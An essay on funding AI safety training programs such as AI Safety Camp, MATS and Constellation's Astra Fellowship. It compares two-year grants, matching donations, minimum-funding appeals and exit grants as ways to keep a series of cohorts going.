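Programs that need rescuing have usually failed to persuade their normal funders. Some were unlucky, but others have got worse, and a funder who rescues them all will keep the weak ones going too. Rescuing a program also keeps staff who might do more good elsewhere. For example, a rescue grant for Atlas in 2023 might only have delayed its founder's move into AI safety work.

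When a program closes, its people and their knowledge often stay in the field. The Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF* explains that when the fund's managers stepped back, they closed it because they believed donors had trusted them in particular. Some planned to keep making grants part time through other funds. The LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has a full-time team, so applicants may eventually get better service.

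A new program may also be a better use of the money. In its announcement of that fund, EA Funds argued that the field has plenty of fellowships and courses but too few ways to start organizations. It thinks a first grant of $25,000 often determines whether a pilot runs. The $101,000 needed to run the camp through two lean years would pay for four such grants. EA Funds expects most early-stage grants to achieve little, so the four would be a better use of the money than the camp only if one did very well.

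But EA Funds' reasoning can also support funding the camp. EA Funds expects a great deal of new money soon and worries that there won't be enough organizations to use it. An established camp is already such an organization, and it can grow without having to find a founder.

Funders also need to be able to stop funding a program, because they would take fewer chances on new ones if they had to keep supporting everything they started. Open Philanthropy's *The Farm Animal Welfare Grantee Experience* describes one solution, a small number of "experimental" grants of up to $300,000. They last no more than two years and can't be renewed, so both sides know from the start when the money will end. The rules come from the farm animal welfare team, but a new AI safety fellowship could use a similar grant.

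Finally, funders can't use money reserved for one program to train people in another. Guaranteeing one MATS cohort of 120 would tie up $4.9 million at Kidd's 2025 figure, enough for 80 camp editions at $61,000 each. If transformative AI arrives within a few years, as Coefficient's staff think it may, a large reserve could still be unspent when it was most needed. This objection is much weaker for the camp, because funding it for two years at the lower level costs only a little more than one extra place at MATS.

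### Astra's restart

Constellation's Astra Fellowship shows that a program can stop for a long time and come back. Constellation planned the first cohort for about 20 people, from 8 January to 1 April 2024. In September 2025, Constellation (2025) invited applications for "the second Astra Fellowship", which began on 5 January 2026, 21 months after the first was due to end.

Constellation gave no reason for the gap, but a shortage of money seems unlikely. Good Ventures' *Constellation* (2024) records two grants totaling $16.75 million in June 2024, two months after the first cohort was due to finish. The grants could pay for fellowships, among other activities.

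The restarted program recovered much of what the first one had built. Constellation's current list of mentors includes Buck Shlegeris and Owain Evans, who mentored in the first cohort, and at least three of the first fellows: Eli Lifland, Romeo Dean and Aryan Bhatt.

Constellation stayed open and well funded while the Astra fellowship lapsed. The camp has no such host, so Astra's return is weak evidence that the camp could have come back as easily.

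Even so, the gap did some harm. More than 80 percent of the first cohort now work full time in AI safety. If another 20 people had taken part in early 2025 and done as well, about 16 of them would be in the field today, though some probably got there anyway through MATS or another program.

### Five ways to fund a series of cohorts

A funder that wants to keep a program going must also decide who carries the risk when money is uncertain.

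| Design | Where tried | What happened | Who carries the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year grant | MATS, from 2025 | Money for at least four cohorts | People whose place or job outlasts the grant |
| Decision before applications open | AI Safety Camp, 11th edition | Appeal a year before the start | Organizers while they wait; a funder who can't yet see the applicants |
| Guaranteed core, optional extra places | MATS, winter 2023–24 | Money for about 50 scholars at first, 63 in the end | Applicants and mentors for the extra places |
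| Minimum-funding appeal | AI Safety Camp, 2024–2026 | Minimum reached all three times | Organizers |
| Matched donations | LTFF, 2023; AI Safety Camp, 2025–26 | LTFF match filled; about $60,000 of the camp's $110,000 claimed | Programs with few other donors |

A grant smaller than the one MATS received can still cover more than one program. Longterm Wiki's *ERA* records a 2025 Open Philanthropy grant of £1,876,458 for two fellowship programs and a conference. With that grant, ERA could plan both fellowships without applying separately for each.

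The drawback of deciding before applications open is that demand can change a lot between cohorts. When applications to MATS jumped in summer 2026, a funder who had fixed the budget early would have missed the chance to fund more good people. Funders would do better to guarantee a core number of places early and decide on the rest once applications are in.

Open Philanthropy staff sometimes ranked parts of a grant separately, because the first $1 million could do much more good than the next, according to *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*. A funder could similarly approve the first part of a fellowship's budget well ahead and decide on the rest later.

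When MATS tried something similar in 2023, each extra place cost only slightly more than the $21,000 Kidd had quoted, so donors had a good idea of what their money would fund. They paid for about two-thirds of the cohort's growth beyond the original 50. MATS put the cost at $24,400 per place for the next cohort. The mentors and scholars for the extra places faced uncertainty, but the staff kept their jobs and the core cohort could go ahead.

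Minimum-funding appeals put the organizers' own pay at risk. They suit a small project that can't start below a certain sum, but they work badly as a way to fund every edition of a program, because the organizers must wait each year to learn whether they still have a job.

Matching grants have become common. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) made about 28 percent of its recommended funding conditional on outside donations. Matching money made up $994,000 of the $1,014,000 it recommended for PIBBSS and $696,000 of the $756,000 for GovAI. The $289,000 for MATS had no such condition. Over several good years, matching may make programs less dependent on SFF, which is SFF's aim. In a lean year, though, other donors are likely to be short of money too, so a program loses both their gifts and the SFF money that would have matched them.

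The two best-documented matches had very different results. EA Funds (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy's $3.5 million match for the LTFF was fully claimed by 21 December, less than four months after the fund's public appeal. The camp needed to raise far less, but nearly half its match went unclaimed, unless other donors gave directly. The LTFF was a well-known fund that supported many projects, while the camp was a single program that several funders had already turned down.

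AI Safety Camp was unusually frank in telling donors that if it failed to claim SFF's matching money, SFF "would not spend the money for a while, and then spend it elsewhere." A donor could therefore double the amount the camp received from their gift, but most of the matching half would eventually have gone to another project. An unclaimed match mainly delays funding for the field as a whole, though the camp's organizers lose pay.

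### When a funder decides to leave

Even a two-year grant leaves a program at risk if the funder waits until the end to decide on the next one. On its farm animal welfare page, Open Philanthropy gives two years as the standard grant length and aims to start renewal reviews at least three months before the money ends. That would be late for a fellowship, though it may suit a charity with steady work all year. On that timetable, a review of MATS's grant could start as late as February 2027, two months after applications open for the summer cohort. If the review took three months, MATS would get an answer in May, with fellows due on 1 June.

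When Open Philanthropy stops supporting a farm animal group, it often gives an "exit grant" worth another year of funding at the same level, but it doesn't guarantee one. It also gave an exit grant to a training program, FABRIC, which runs camps for talented students. That grant was $582,000, about a year's operating costs. A year gives an organization time to look for other donors, though it may not find enough. In 2025, SFF recommended $85,000 for FABRIC, including $75,000 that depended on matching donations. The full $85,000 was about 15 percent of the exit grant.

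A funder could promise the exit year in the original grant. It would pay for that year only if it left, at about $61,000 for the camp or $11.8 million for MATS. With that guarantee, MATS could offer a fellow a 12-month extension in April 2027 without knowing whether Coefficient would renew. Coefficient could still end its support, and MATS could stop taking new fellows while it finished training its current ones.
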